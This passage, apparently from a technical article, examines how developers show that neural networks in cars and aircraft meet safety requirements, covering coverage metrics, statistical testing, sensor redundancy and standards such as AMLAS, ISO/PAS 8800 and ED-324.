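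All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on sequences with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one. Some networks rejected these, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted them. A few decided by the first bracket alone, which they did not do on sequences like those in training. A million examples had therefore not reliably taught the networks the nesting rule, although it can be stated in one sentence. Which rule a network followed depended partly on its number of layers, a training setting and the seed.

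Li and colleagues deliberately removed every example that would have distinguished the rules, whereas real data usually contain some. Adding a few such examples might have been enough. But developers can add them on purpose only if they know that the distinction matters, in which case they could also write it as a requirement.

The refinement rule makes the objection precise. Let L mean that the network's answers match the labels on every training example. L implies the high-level requirement only if we assume that the network treats all other inputs as people intended, which is most of what the developers have to show. This assumption is unnecessary when the dataset contains every possible case, as the ACAS X table of collision-avoidance advice does. Developers also do not treat individual examples as binding. They would reject code that violated a single low-level requirement, but they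 accept a network that gets some training images wrong, which is correct when the labels are wrong.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that data can replace low-level requirements, but it doesn't rule out reviewing data as if they were requirements. Such a review found the contradiction in the wet landing and the missing umbrellas in JAAD, neither of which would have shown up in a recall figure. Delseny and colleagues treat data as one part of the specification, which is easier to defend because it also allows written requirements.

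D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing for every required behaviour that ordinary test accuracy does not guarantee. The drone's developers would write down that a smooth landing on a wet strip counts as a landing, record several such landings, and test each newly trained network on the recordings, even if the data and the training program had not changed.

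## What testing can show when the requirement is incomplete

The drone's developers can test landings on a wet strip only because somebody has thought of wet strips. Testers of hand-written code depend on foresight too, but they can also use the code's structure to find behaviour that neither the tests nor the requirements cover. Researchers have tried for almost a decade to do something similar for neural networks, with little success.

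### How tests tie code to requirements

A unit test runs one small piece of a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Engineers write these tests from the low-level requirements, not from the code, and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. Statement coverage counts the lines that ran, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision that occurred. If a line never ran, engineers have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

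Suppose the requirements mention only weight on both wheels as a condition for deploying the thrust reversers, but a programmer has added code that also lets them deploy when one wheel is turning fast. Tests based on the requirements may never run the added code. Measuring code coverage would show that they had missed it.

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The A320's rule that both shock absorbers must be compressed needs three tests: both compressed, only the left compressed, and only the right compressed. The third test reproduces the Warsaw case, and the software would have passed it because it followed its specification. Coverage cannot correct a requirement, though writing the third test might have prompted somebody to question this one.

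### Covering neurons instead of lines

The code that runs a network mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds up the results. Processing a single image typically executes nearly all of it, whatever the weights are. A network with random weights would therefore get the same statement coverage as the trained one.

Researchers instead measured coverage of neurons, the small units whose outputs the network combines. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that a test set is more likely to find a fault in an ordinary program if it covers more statements, so tests of a network should cover as much neuron activity as possible. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to DeepXplore, a 2017 system that measured the share of neurons whose output exceeded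 a threshold in at least one test.

Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates, is easy to raise. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports that faulty behaviour still appeared after coverage reached 100 per cent. Later measures divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections, or adapt MC/DC to networks. *NPC* (2022) objects that a coarse measure can miss part of a network's decision logic, while a fine one needs a huge number of inputs. It is also unclear whether activating one more neuron corresponds to any new decision.

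Kim and colleagues examined a leading coverage measure from 2023 that uses no thresholds and gives higher scores to test sets that spread out the neurons' outputs. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls even though the testers have run more tests. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers it, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the ±10 tests run first and 62.5 if the ±5 tests run first. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing only the order lowered the measure by up to 10.42 per cent. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot know when to stop.

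The older threshold measures avoid these faults but share a more basic one, which is that no requirement refers to an individual neuron. Engineers can look up which requirement an unexecuted line of code belongs to, but if a neuron stays inactive, nobody can tell whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or nothing is wrong. Such measures can still help a program generate varied test images, a use that Kim and colleagues accept.

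### Meeting the target and choosing the target

Without a structure to cover, developers have to rely on how often the network is right. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, write the inference from tests to safety as an approximate equality:

share of test cases in which P holds ≈ probability in operation that G holds.

Safety requires a guarantee G, such as the car taking no dangerous action. Developers cannot tell from a set of photographs whether G holds, so they test a property P instead, such as the detector finding each labelled pedestrian.

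The two sides can differ by chance because the test set is finite. They can also differ because the test cases do not resemble the conditions of use, or because P is not what safety requires. Collecting more cases of the same kind reduces only the effect of chance, which sample-size formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality bound. A large test can therefore establish whether the network meets its target, meaning a certain recall on pictures of this kind with labels of this kind, but not whether that target is the right one.

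Developers commonly collect one set of recordings, train on most of it and test on the rest. Suppose nobody thought of umbrellas, so no recording contains one, and the network finds 99.5 per cent of pedestrians without umbrellas but only half of those with them. If one pedestrian in 100 carries an umbrella, the network finds 99.0 per cent of all pedestrians on the road. On a wet evening when half of them carry one, it finds about 75 per cent. The test result is 99.5 per cent in both cases, and testing on 100 times as many images from the same source would not change it.

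Labels have the same effect. If the labelling instructions leave out people on scooters, a network that fails to detect those people scores no worse on the test, because the test labels follow the same instructions as the training labels. A test set can help with the second question only if someone who understands the task differently chooses the cases, as when Gauerhof and colleagues compared their videos with the British climate.

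### How much 40,000 tests are worth

Some researchers try to account for doubts about the test data when they calculate the result. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024), a network has to reach a recall of 98 per cent, and it passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5 per cent. But a check of 1,000 labels finds three wrong, and the developers are not certain that the test data represent the conditions of use. Including both doubts lowers the estimate to 98.76 per cent and puts its lower confidence bound below the target.

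The calculation uses subjective logic, which splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. After r passes and s failures, the belief is r/(r + s + 2), the disbelief is s/(r + s + 2) and the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). The uncertainty falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of tests grows. A single estimate of success is the belief plus half of the uncertainty.

One opinion can also discount another. The label check gives a belief of 997/1,002, or 0.995, that a label is right. To apply this discount, we multiply the belief and disbelief from the tests by 0.995 and add the remainder to uncertainty. A second discount accounts for representativeness, and setting its belief to 0.99 reproduces the published estimate. The table reconstructs the steps. Its lower bound is the value that recall exceeds with 95 per cent probability.

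| Evidence included | Estimated recall | Lower bound | Equivalent number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 99.50% | 99.4% | 40,000 |
| Also the label check | 99.25% | 98.4% | 395 |
| Also a belief of 0.99 in representativeness | 98.76% | 96.9% | 131 |

The bound falls so far because, after both discounts, the opinion is no firmer than one based on 131 tests with perfect data (last column). Running 4 million tests instead of 40,000 would leave the estimate at 98.76 per cent, because the doubts are about the data, not the number of tests. The developers would do better to check more labels.

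A direct calculation supports the result for the labels. At three errors in 1,000, about 120 of the 40,000 labels are wrong, compared with only 200 failed tests. If every wrong label hid a failure, the recall would be 99.2 per cent, close to the 99.25 per cent in the table.

The discount for representativeness is less well supported, because the 0.99 is a judgement. A judgement of 0.95 would lower the estimate to 96.8 per cent. Counting half of the uncertainty as success is a convention, and counting 90 per cent of it would raise the estimate to 99.4 per cent. The method requires people to state their doubts and shows how much the estimate depends on them, but it cannot account for problems that nobody has thought of. It also takes the target of 98 per cent as given, although Burton, Herd and Zacchi note that it is often unclear how developers should choose such targets or how they relate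 to the safety requirement.

### Driving until the numbers are good enough

Testing the whole car on real roads avoids many of these substitutions. Collisions need no labels, and traffic supplies umbrellas whether or not anyone thought of them. Suppose the requirement is an average of at least 3.85 million kilometres between collisions. If collisions occur independently and at a constant rate, a car that only just misses the requirement has a probability of

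e^(−d/3.85)

of driving d million kilometres without one. Setting this to 5 per cent gives d = 3.00 × 3.85, or about 11.5 million kilometres. A hundred cars driving eight hours a day at 60 km/h would need about eight months. If one collision occurs along the way, the distance rises to 18.3 million kilometres.

A car that only just meets the requirement has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through this test without a collision. To have a 90 per cent chance, a car would have to average about 109 million kilometres between collisions, 28 times the requirement. Developers can shorten the test to 3.85 million kilometres if they accept a lower confidence of 63 per cent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that reducing the confidence without a sound argument could count as negligence.

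Deaths are much rarer than collisions. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated from German figures for 2019 that an average human driver covers at least 250 million kilometres for each fatal accident they cause. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car matches this would take about 750 million kilometres of driving. They also calculated that testing the perception network alone would take 1.5 trillion labelled images in the best case, assuming that people expect automated cars to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers. Labelling these images would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's yearly output at the time.

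### Why an update reopens the question

All these kilometres are evidence about one version of the software. When engineers change a line of hand-written code, they can trace which requirements and tests it affects and often argue that the rest is unchanged. Retraining can change any of the weights, so the new network may miss people the old one found. Strictly, the count of kilometres therefore starts again at zero after each retraining. Testing more versions also makes it more likely that an inadequate one will pass by luck. If a company tested 20 versions that all only just missed the requirement, each over a new 11.5 million kilometres, the probability that at least one would pass is 64 per cent.

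BMW reduces the effort of testing by recording its test drives. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. On a test track, engineers record the sensor data together with the true positions of objects, so they can test each new version on the recordings without repeating the drives.

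Testing on recorded drives works for perception, because the network's outputs don't affect what the sensors recorded. It works less well for the whole car, because a car that braked earlier would have been somewhere else and recorded different images. Developers could also gradually fit the software to the recordings. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the validation data separate and restricting the development team's access to it.

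### Estimates for each situation

Nobody can drive far enough to settle the matter, so developers try to get more out of the data they have. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the ODD into situations and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested a detector on 10,000 driving photographs from a public collection. It found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 65.3 per cent. In clear daylight the recall was 65.0 per cent, but in fog at dawn or dusk the detector found only 5 of 22 people. For that situation, the formula above gives an estimated recall of 25 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 12 to 40 per cent.

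Even the top of the range for fog is far below the recall in clear daylight. Provided that the 22 people do not all come from a few photographs, this is already a reason to keep the car off foggy roads, though Herd and colleagues treat the foggy case mainly as a reason to collect more data. Combining the situations gives the same overall recall of 65.3 per cent, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty.

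The method is meant for cars on the road, where a network could run without controlling anything while the car records the network's successes and failures. If the car is 80 per cent sure it is in one situation and 20 per cent sure it is in another, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second. Herd and colleagues tested this updating only in a simulation that always supplied the true situation.

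The estimates are valid only if three assumptions hold. The failure rate has to be constant within each situation, although at night a person in dark clothing may be much harder to detect than one in light clothing. The car has to identify the situation correctly, because assigning results from clear days to fog makes the estimated reliability in fog too high. The list of situations also has to be complete, as with Salay and colleagues' division by conditions.

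Developers can miss the effect of even a listed condition if they test conditions one at a time. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data on how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that is partly in the lane. Turning the vehicle by 30 degrees has no effect on this distance at low speed but a large effect at high speed. A hundred experiments that changed one factor at a time, starting from low speed, did not reveal the effect. No number of repetitions could have revealed it, because the experiments never combined the turn with high speed. Testing every combination of four factors revealed it in 96 experiments.

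### Several sensors that check each other

Redundancy promises a much larger saving. In a simplified example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect the person. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. To allow for the limited data, the engineers estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two of them fail is

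p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the combined system from the outside would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, roughly 100 times as many. The vote-counting program is short and hand-written, so engineers can require full line and branch coverage for it and need statistics only for the networks.

This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, some shared cause defeats two sensors at once. That alone would raise the failure probability about tenfold, yet a test of 1,000 encounters would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including such a case. A stationary object is a realistic example, since Werling and colleagues report that both radar and lidar can have trouble separating one from the background.

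Gottschalk and colleagues measured how far networks fail together. They trained networks separately, with different data and designs, to classify small images. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation of nearly 0.60. If two networks each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each network fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail once in 100 million cases. With a correlation of ρ = 0.60, both fail about once in 17,000 cases, so the second network adds little. Even a correlation of 0.001 would make joint failures 11 times as frequent as they would be if the networks failed independently.

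Giving the networks different views of an object lowered the correlation, but not enough to give the full saving. Training them to make different errors could bring the correlation to zero, but made each network worse. These were toy datasets, and a real camera and radar differ more than two views of a digit do, but the same arithmetic applies. Two independent networks would each need about 37,000 tests to support a joint limit of one failure in 100 million. If their correlation were 0.001, those tests would almost certainly contain no joint failure, so they could not reveal the correlation. The case for independence therefore has to come from knowledge of how the sensors fail.

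BMW's engineers try to supply that knowledge. They use different kinds of sensor, train the networks on separately collected data, and model the causes that affect several parts of the car at once. In one worked example, the engineers estimated, by simulation with such a model, that the risk of injury from a partly blocked lane was about ten times the permitted total. They then added a requirement limiting the car's speed relative to traffic in the neighbouring lanes.

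### Learning from cars on the road

Field monitoring is the only one of these replies that deals with conditions nobody has thought of. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked some hazards and that traffic may change, perhaps because of automated cars themselves. In their example, a team working around the clock examines every emergency manoeuvre that a customer's car makes to reach a safe state. If these manoeuvres cluster on a stretch of road, BMW shuts the system off there. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, likewise conclude that developers must keep refining the safety argument after release.

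This works only if something registers the failure. A car that detects a problem and stops leaves a record. If all its sensors miss a pedestrian who steps back in time, the car drives on and there may be nothing to examine. Disagreement between sensors can reveal a miss by one of them but not a miss they all share, and shared misses matter most to the argument that redundancy makes the system safe. Werling and colleagues report that the BMW system is operating within expected norms, but give no figures.

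A company that relies on monitoring also assumes that the risk is acceptable while it is still learning, so monitoring cannot replace the evidence for releasing the car. When monitoring reveals a new condition, developers can add it to the requirements, collect examples and retrain the network, but they then need new evidence for the retrained version.

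## What standards and assurance methods require instead

Developers who cannot write low-level requirements for a network still have to convince someone, often a regulator, that it is safe. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed substitutes for these requirements, including accuracy targets, requirements on the training data and records of the training process. Most of these proposals also require developers to justify the link between the substitute and the original safety requirement, but include little guidance on how.

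### AMLAS

York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the most help with the upward link. It divides the work into six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage adds a part to the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the component is acceptably safe in its setting. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians and counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

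In the first stage, engineers set requirements for the component that would apply whatever technology it used, such as identifying pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. In the second, they translate these into quantities that developers can measure on a network, because nobody can measure risk on a network directly. The translated requirements always include performance requirements, which set figures such as accuracy or position error, and robustness requirements, which set the range of conditions where the network has to achieve those figures.

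AMLAS requires developers to argue, as a separate claim in the safety case, that the requirements on the network are a valid development of the requirements on the component. They must explain how they turned real-world concepts into measurable ones and say which parts of the original requirement they could not carry over. They then check the new requirements against the original intent, either by having experts review the documents or by simulating a system whose component obeys the new requirements and observing what happens.

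Simulation can be a more thorough check, but only if the simulated component makes the worst errors that the requirements allow. If a requirement permits one miss in ten frames on average, a simulation with scattered misses does not test what happens when the network misses ten frames in a row.

Some of the guidance's own examples would fail such a check. One applies Gauerhof and colleagues' 10 per cent limit on the size of labelled boxes to the boxes the network draws. A network that draws no boxes meets this limit. Another example allows a position error of 5 pixels. Suppose a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road has 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view, and the car estimates distance from how far below the horizon a pedestrian's feet appear. The feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away would appear about 41 pixels below the horizon, so a 5-pixel error could make the pedestrian seem anywhere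 from 45 to 57 metres away. A third example, also about pedestrians, allows an error of only 50 centimetres.

### What an average precision of 0.90 guarantees

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) apply AMLAS to an automated car that has to stop at stop signs. They start with the number of signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, which engineers could set by comparing the car with a careful human driver. Dividing that number by the number of signs on such a journey gives the acceptable probability of missing any given sign. The camera's frame rate and the software that combines the detections determine how many frames the network has to get right, and the braking distance determines how early it has to do so.

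Paterson and colleagues do not give figures for these steps, but they arrive at three requirements on the detector. They then replace these with one requirement on the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. They choose this score because it combines recall, precision and how well the bounding boxes fit. However, a network can reach 0.90 and still violate any of the three requirements.

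| Requirement on the detector | What a network that scores 0.90 could do |
|---|---|
| Detect a stop sign in 95% of frames when it is within 80 metres | Miss it in 10% of those frames |
| Report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames | Report one in 5% of frames without a sign |
| Place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position | Place a sign 80 metres away at 96 metres |

The first row follows from how average precision is calculated. A network that finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms scores 0.90.

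For the second row, take 1,000 images with a stop sign and 1,000 without. If the network finds 950 of the signs, and its precision stays at or above 0.95 until it has found all 950, it scores at least 0.90 and just meets the first requirement. But a precision of 0.95 allows 50 false alarms, which could all be in the 1,000 images without a sign.

The third row arises because the score measures how well a box fits the sign in the image, not the distance error in metres. A box that counts as correct at an IoU (the overlap measure) of 0.7 can be 16 per cent too small in both width and height. A car that judged distance from the size of the sign would then place the sign 16 metres too far away. Keeping the error within 1.2 metres at that range would require an IoU of about 0.97.

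Paterson and colleagues recognise that IoU is not a distance. They propose that developers calculate distances from the video and show that an IoU too low for the score also violates the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that the required score is no stricter than necessary, but developers need to show that it is strict enough. They would have to establish the converse, that any network that violates the 1.2-metre limit also fails on the score.

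Developers could avoid the problem by testing the three requirements directly. Paterson and colleagues come close to this when they choose between trained networks. They suggest plotting each network's missed signs against its false alarms and selecting one with the best trade-off. Their open questions include how to define precise metrics for safety requirements on machine learning and how to justify the desired properties of data from a safety perspective.

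### AMLAS in other fields

Researchers have also applied all of AMLAS to a network that detects wildfires from satellite images. According to Paterson and colleagues, the safety argument focuses on two hazards, missing a real emergency and reporting a false one, and shows how each stage of the process controls them. As with the stop sign, a single accuracy figure could not be the requirement, because someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each fire detected.

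The most informative case is a network that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After hospitals began to use it, a hazard emerged that had been missed during design. The network could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. Such a result would pass a test of classification accuracy. Because of this discovery, the developers returned to the hazard analysis in the first stage. In this case the method did help recover an unwritten condition, but only after the system was in use.

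### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the existing car safety standards with requirements for systems that contain AI. Hawkins (2025) explains in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example from the British standards body BSI, that developers must trace each AI safety requirement either to a requirement, assumption or critical scenario from outside the AI system, or to a known cause of the system's weaknesses. They must also justify why the refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the original ones, and trace the data requirements to the AI requirements.

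Developers therefore must give a reason for any link they record, but they have to find the reason themselves. Hawkins, who also co-wrote AMLAS, uses the same stop-sign requirements, score of 0.90 and reversed argument about distance. The example shows how the documents fit together, but it is not independent evidence that the method preserves intent.

ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the AI's developers to tell the engineers responsible for the whole car if the AI meets its requirements only in some conditions. Those engineers can then restrict where the car drives or add another safeguard. Under DO-178C, derived requirements similarly go back to the system safety assessment.

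In the example, data requirements replace low-level requirements but still leave developers room for interpretation. The car is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images come from Germany and show 43 kinds of sign. One requirement allows only signs found in the UK, so the developers remove images of other signs, but this does not add any missing British ones. Another requires equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. Some wildlife warnings are too rare, so the developers merge them into a single class. This balances the dataset, but the network no longer has to tell those signs apart.

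Another requirement is to include images of each viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed levels of these six factors give 1,728 possible combinations. If all were viable, 52,000 images would provide about 30 per combination, which is fewer than one for each kind of sign. There are too few images of heavy rain in particular. The developers add artificial images, using formulas for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. The detector's behaviour in heavy rain then depends partly on how well another network depicts it, and the developers check this by inspecting a random sample of the generated images.

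Interpreting the robustness test also requires human judgement. The chosen network keeps its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on a scale of image changes. But the requirement covers fog that is "low", "med" or "high", so somebody has to decide how thick a fog 0.5 represents. Hawkins wants the network to be at least as good as a competent driver at spotting stop signs in fog. Hu and colleagues' experiments with people suggest a way to measure that, but the example does not include this comparison.

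### Learning assurance in aviation

European aviation guidance concentrates on the learning process. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain EASA's concept of learning assurance. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and performs well on new and disturbed inputs. Aircraft development is usually drawn as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and up through testing. EASA adds a second V for preparing data, training the model and checking the trained model, which makes a W.

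Under this guidance, developers document how they produced each version of a network, from the raw recordings to the final training run. These records help investigators find the cause of a fault. This traceability differs from the kind that links a low-level requirement to its parent, because the records can show which landings were used to produce a network but not why those landings were enough for the requirement.

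The guidance's objective for generalisation also requires applicants to put a numerical bound on how much worse the network might do on new data. That addresses whether the network meets its target, but not whether the target is right. EASA set up the project behind its *MLEAP Final Report* to recommend methods and tools for meeting its objectives, because it was not yet clear which ones would be practical.

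Regulators compensate for these gaps by limiting where airlines can use networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only networks that have finished learning before use, and only below the two most critical levels, A and B. That would exclude a network that decides when thrust reversers may deploy, but could allow Pai's "No Entry" alert.

The FAA has so far worked case by case. Its first example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The function is at level D and the pilot makes the decision, so an error would do little harm. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could show compliance. The case is also unusually easy because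 developers can use the original algorithm, if it gives the right recommendation, to check the network on any input, as Christensen and colleagues did with the ACAS X table.

### ARP6983/ED-324

A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working since 2019 on a common standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, starts from the problem that engineers cannot directly trace a learned low-level design to the function it serves.

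The draft instead sets requirements on performance, data quality and process at the system level, and makes them stricter as the possible effects of a failure get worse. According to the presentation, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance." That is true only if the thresholds come from the safety requirement, and the lane-centring study shows how hard they are to derive. The presentation lists objectives for the development process but gives no method for deriving a threshold.

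The first issue of ED-324 covers only networks that are trained on labelled data and do not learn in use, and only up to level C. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments in August 2025, while the committee was working through about 1,800 from a first ballot. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. A EUROCAE document list gave June 2027 as the target for supporting information, so even on the original schedule, users of the standard would have had to wait a year for it.

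### Intent as a claim of its own

The FAA and NASA have been studying an approach that starts from what developers must establish instead of prescribing a process. Anyone seeking approval for a product has to show that it has three Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
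- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Intent is the claim that there is no semantic gap. Under DO-178C, a team could satisfy every objective on requirements without stating that claim. Here someone must state it and support it with evidence, so that a reviewer can reject it.

*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a research report for the FAA, applies the properties to the backup battery of a flight recorder. Two small networks estimate the battery's charge and long-term health, which could avoid unnecessary maintenance. An error would have minor effects, so the system is at level D.

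Like Banks and Ashmore, Paul and colleagues treat training data as roughly equivalent to low-level requirements, but they draw a different conclusion. DO-178C does not require anyone to review low-level requirements at level D, so Paul and colleagues drop the conditions that the training data must be free of malicious or incorrect examples and that developers used the intended data. The analogy is misleading here because a programmer at level D still works from high-level requirements, even if nobody reviews the more detailed ones, while a network has only the data to learn from. In the charge example, the data came from one of the four available batteries, and a reviewer might have asked whether one was enough.

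Innocuity was harder to show. Engineers can search ordinary software for code that no requirement calls for, but they can't identify the unnecessary parts of a network. Paul and colleagues instead argue that if engineers list every way the network's behaviour could contribute to a hazard, and add a requirement that prevents or contains each one, no part of the network can do unacceptable harm. The reasoning is valid but, like the misperception patterns, it depends on a complete list.

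### Aligning an aircraft with the runway

The later report by Paul and colleagues, from July 2026, applies the three properties to a much more critical system. The report is research, not FAA policy. In its hypothetical design, three cameras on an aircraft film the runway after touchdown. A network for each camera estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing. A flight management system combines the estimates, and the autopilot steers. Because a failure could be catastrophic, this is a level A system, a more critical level than either EASA or the draft standard would allow.

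| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Perception system | Compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centre line during approach and landing |
| Network | Compute the same angle when it receives a filtered image |
| Training data | Include artificially varied examples covering all known variations, other than deliberate attacks, that can affect the output |
| Flight management system | Announce a failure when all three networks disagree for 10 consecutive cycles |

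The requirement on training data takes the place of the low-level requirements. Paul and colleagues classify it as a derived requirement, meaning that it does not trace to a higher-level requirement. They arrive at it by asking how the network could fail and what would prevent that. This gives a reason for the requirement, but meeting it does not guarantee correct output, because a network trained on suitably varied images can still compute the wrong angle. Paul and colleagues call the requirement notional and do not analyse its quality.

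The Intent property reveals a larger omission in this example. The requirements mention the angle but not the distance from the centre line, which the network also estimates and its designers evidently wanted. An aircraft could roll parallel to the centre line with its wheels on the grass, and a network that reported an angle of zero would be correct. The requirements also set no limit on the error. A reviewer would therefore have grounds to reject the claim that the definition is complete.

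The data are open to similar questions. The system requirement covers approach as well as landing, but the images come from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna moving along one runway. The chosen network's error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and in overcast conditions, but 15.7 at night. The score combines the squared errors in distance and angle, so it does not show whether the aircraft would stay on the runway at night.

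The last requirement is needed because a network cannot detect its own mistake on an image unlike those in its training data. Paul and colleagues classify such a mistake as normal behaviour for a network but also as a failure condition, since it could cause an accident. They rely on the other two networks to reveal it. But if two networks make the same error, the three outputs do not all differ, and the system issues no announcement. The count also restarts if two networks agree for a single cycle. One version of the design has no human to take over, so an announcement alone would not keep the aircraft on the runway.

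Paul and colleagues deliberately leave open how engineers should show that each condition of the argument holds. Other questions they leave unanswered include how to estimate a network's probability of failure, how to test whether data represent complex operating conditions, and how to detect failures in use. The Overarching Properties therefore make the upward link harder to overlook, but they do not provide the reasons for it.

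### Models of the environment and formal requirements

Researchers at York proposed in 2026 that engineers build causal models of the operating environment, to write down more of what they usually leave unstated. A list of conditions such as the one for stop signs has separate entries for rain, glare and darkness, whereas a causal model can record that rain both obscures a sign and makes the road reflect headlights. This would make some of the assumptions K in the refinement rule explicit enough to question. Engineers still have to decide which causes belong in the model.

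REACT, a tool proposed in 2025, uses language models to turn requirements in ordinary English into formal ones. SemaLens, proposed the same year, uses models that handle both text and images to check pictures against concepts people understand. Such tools could make it easier to find contradictions between requirements, or gaps in a test set. But an engineer has to confirm that the formal version matches the intended meaning of the original. And a model used to check whether a picture contains a pedestrian is also a trained network with no complete definition of "pedestrian", so its agreement with the detector is weak evidence that the detector is right if both learned from similar pictures.

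### Hand-written checks beside the network

Engineers can also move part of the requirement from the network to a conventional safety function, a hand-written program with an ordinary chain of requirements that checks or overrides the network's output. In Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope, for example, a programmed obstacle detector limits what the car may do. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues allow less demanding requirements on a network if a component without machine learning provides redundancy. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, however, EASA does not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system.

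Banks and Ashmore object that a conventional safety function may cancel the benefit of using a network. For example, their landing drone could have a hand-written check that blocks the output "landed" whenever the altimeter reads more than 10 feet. Engineers could trace and test this check completely, and it would prevent a false "landed" above 10 feet as long as the altimeter works. But on a wet strip the altimeter can read too high, so the check could also block a correct "landed" in one of the cases for which the developers wanted a network. If they let the network override the check there, safety would depend on the network again.

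The objection is weaker when the check and the network use different information. Hawkins mentions that a car could use its GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is there. A program could then ignore a reported stop sign on a stretch of motorway where the map shows no junction. The network would still be useful at ordinary junctions, and the car would brake less often for signs that do not exist. But the program might also ignore a real sign put up for roadworks, unless the engineers had thought of roadworks when they wrote the check.

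## Systems in which one network runs from camera to steering

AMLAS and similar standards start from a component with a definite job, such as reporting stop signs. Some companies now train one large network to turn camera images into a path for the car, or directly into steering and braking. Engineers can still state what the car must do, but they may find no output inside the network that a more detailed requirement could apply to.

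### Requirements for perception, prediction and planning

A modular driving system splits the task into three parts. Perception reports what is around the car, prediction estimates where other road users will go, and planning chooses the car's path and speed. Engineers define the format in which each part passes its results to the next, so they can give each part its own requirement. For "the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing" and a car travelling at 60 km/h, the requirements might be:

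- Perception reports pedestrians as Gauerhof and colleagues required, from 50 metres away and within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- Prediction marks each pedestrian who could be in the car's path within the next five seconds.
- Planning stops the car short of everyone whom prediction has marked.

If a test car hits a dummy, engineers can read the data that passed between the parts and find out which one failed.

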